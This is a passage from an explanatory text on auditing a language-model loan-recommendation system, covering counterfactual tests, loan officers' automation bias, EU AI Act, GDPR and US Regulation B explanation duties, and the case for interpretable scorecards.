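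An auditor without access to activations can partly replace the internal tests by choosing districts carefully. The auditor can compare postcodes that differ in racial makeup but not in house prices, then postcodes that differ in prices but not in racial makeup. A gap in only the first comparison would suggest that the model responds to race or to another property that varies with it. The auditor still cannot test whether this response depends on an internal representation of racial makeup.

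Running the internal tests on an open model instead would not show anything for certain about the model behind the API, even if both models gave the same verdicts. It would be better for the developer to run the auditor's code and return the results, though the auditor would have to trust that the developer had used the right model. The auditor could partly check this by comparing the tested model's verdicts on a set of secret test files with the API's verdicts. The same files could also reveal an unannounced update.

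Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can use this power to check developers' compliance and investigate systemic risks, but the article does not give a lender or an applicant the right to examine a model.

### The model and the loan officer

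The gap in approval rates between two groups can be larger in the final decisions than in the model's recommendations. Suppose the edited model recommends approving 59% of group A files and 58% of group B files. Officers accept all of the recommended approvals but overrule 10% of the recommended denials in group A and 5% in group B. The final approval rates are then 59 + 4.1 = 63.1% and 58 + 2.1 = 60.1%, so the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 3.

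A lender should not assume that officers will correct a biased model. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on résumé screening in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

An auditor cannot study an officer the way they study the model, because the officer may remember a file from the first reading, and nobody can replace one of the officer's thoughts with the corresponding thought from another case. Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin involves the same difficulty, which limits the auditor to estimating average effects.

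A randomised experiment can measure these averages. Each officer sees a file only once, with the postcode and recommendation each chosen at random. Comparing approval rates across the four combinations separates the influence of the advice from the officers' own response to the postcode. The experiment should use past or invented applications, because random advice on live applications would be unfair to the applicants. Officers may take more care when they know they are being studied, so the lender should also check how often they overrule the model in ordinary work.

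Explaining the model's advice therefore does not always explain the decision. If the model recommended denial because of the postcode, but the officer denied the loan because of the debt ratio, an accurate account of the model would give Carter the wrong reason.

### Legal duties to explain

As of December 2026, the main European and American rules differ in who must receive an explanation and what it must contain. Article 13 of the AI Act covers information for organisations that use high-risk systems. These systems must be transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. When appropriate, they must also report its performance for particular groups.

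The 2026 amendments postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems for employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems on the market by that date generally fall under the new rules only if their design later changes significantly.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right is especially relevant to decision support because the decision need not be fully automated.

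The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The amendments did not postpone it, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before then. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

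The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. It must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used.

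This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a loan officer's involvement may put a case outside it, but only if that involvement is real. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

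The CFPB stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that these duties apply no matter how complex the algorithm is. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025 (NCLC, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022), but the statute and regulation the circular quoted still require specific reasons.

A separate change affects how much a gap between groups matters. A new CFPB rule removed the "effects test", or disparate impact, from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a seemingly neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) does not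 list the notice requirement among the provisions the rule amends.

The new rule probably makes an 8-point gap alone weaker evidence in a Regulation B claim. Evidence that the model used race may matter more, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits discrimination based on race.

### Results that could serve as legal reasons

Field replacements are the best source of reasons to give an applicant. If lowering Carter's debt ratio from 41% to 33% raises *m* from −0.4 to +0.5, and the officer followed the model's advice, then "debt-to-income ratio too high" is an accurate reason for the denial. The lender should choose the replacement values in advance, such as the typical values among approved applicants, because a larger change can make any field look more important.

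Replacing the postcode also turned Carter's denial into an approval, so naming only the debt ratio would be misleading. The CFPB's circular quotes the official interpretation that a lender using a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But a lender that names the postcode gives Carter evidence for a discrimination complaint. The only satisfactory solution is to fix the model before it advises on real applications.

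Replacements are useful under the GDPR for the same reason. In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. For Carter, this could be the highest debt ratio at which the model would have recommended approval. If two fields overlap, like the payslip and the bank statement, the lender needs to replace them together as well as separately.

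The other results are less suitable:

- **Attribution scores** can suggest which fields to replace, but the lender should give a reason only after a replacement confirms it.
- **A probe result** shows that information is present, not that the model considered it.
- **A patching result** may be accurate, but "three heads in layers 14 to 16" does not help anyone to contest a refusal. It belongs in the technical record for a regulator or court.
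- **The model's written reasoning** is acceptable only if tests confirm the reasons it gives.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain. Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes explaining the procedure as an alternative to disclosing the algorithm, with closed proceedings where trade secrets are an obstacle. Replacement results fit this arrangement well because they can show an applicant what mattered without revealing the model's weights.

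### The case for interpretable models

A lender could avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin reasons that an explanation that approximates a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate when the data has meaningful fields. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

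The argument is strong for the Carter file, which has only six short fields. A scorecard could start at 10 points, subtract 4 for a debt ratio above 40% and 2 for each missed payment, and approve anyone with at least 5. Carter would get 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points and could see that either a lower debt ratio or a clean payment record would have been enough. The lender could leave out the postcode and would know without a probe that the scorecard does not use it. The scorecard might still produce a gap between groups through debts or payment records, so the lender would have to compare real outcomes instead of counterfactual pairs.

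Rudin's objection to approximations does not apply to every method. Counterfactual pairs and activation patching use the actual model, so their results are exact for the change tested. The objection does apply to attribution patching and to the replacement models behind attribution graphs. The CFPB made a related point in a footnote to its circular, saying that lenders must be able to validate such approximations and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

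A scorecard also cannot read the text that many decisions depend on, such as a patient's message or an applicant's account of why a business failed. Language models that are interpretable by design might help, but readable labels do not guarantee control over a model's decisions, as the failed attempt to correct Steerling-8B's triage errors showed.

A lender can combine the two approaches by having a language model extract facts from the text and a scorecard use them to make the recommendation. An officer can then check each fact against the application. The extraction still needs testing with counterfactual pairs, because a model that records "stable employment" more readily for one group would bias the recommendation even if the scorecard itself looked fair.
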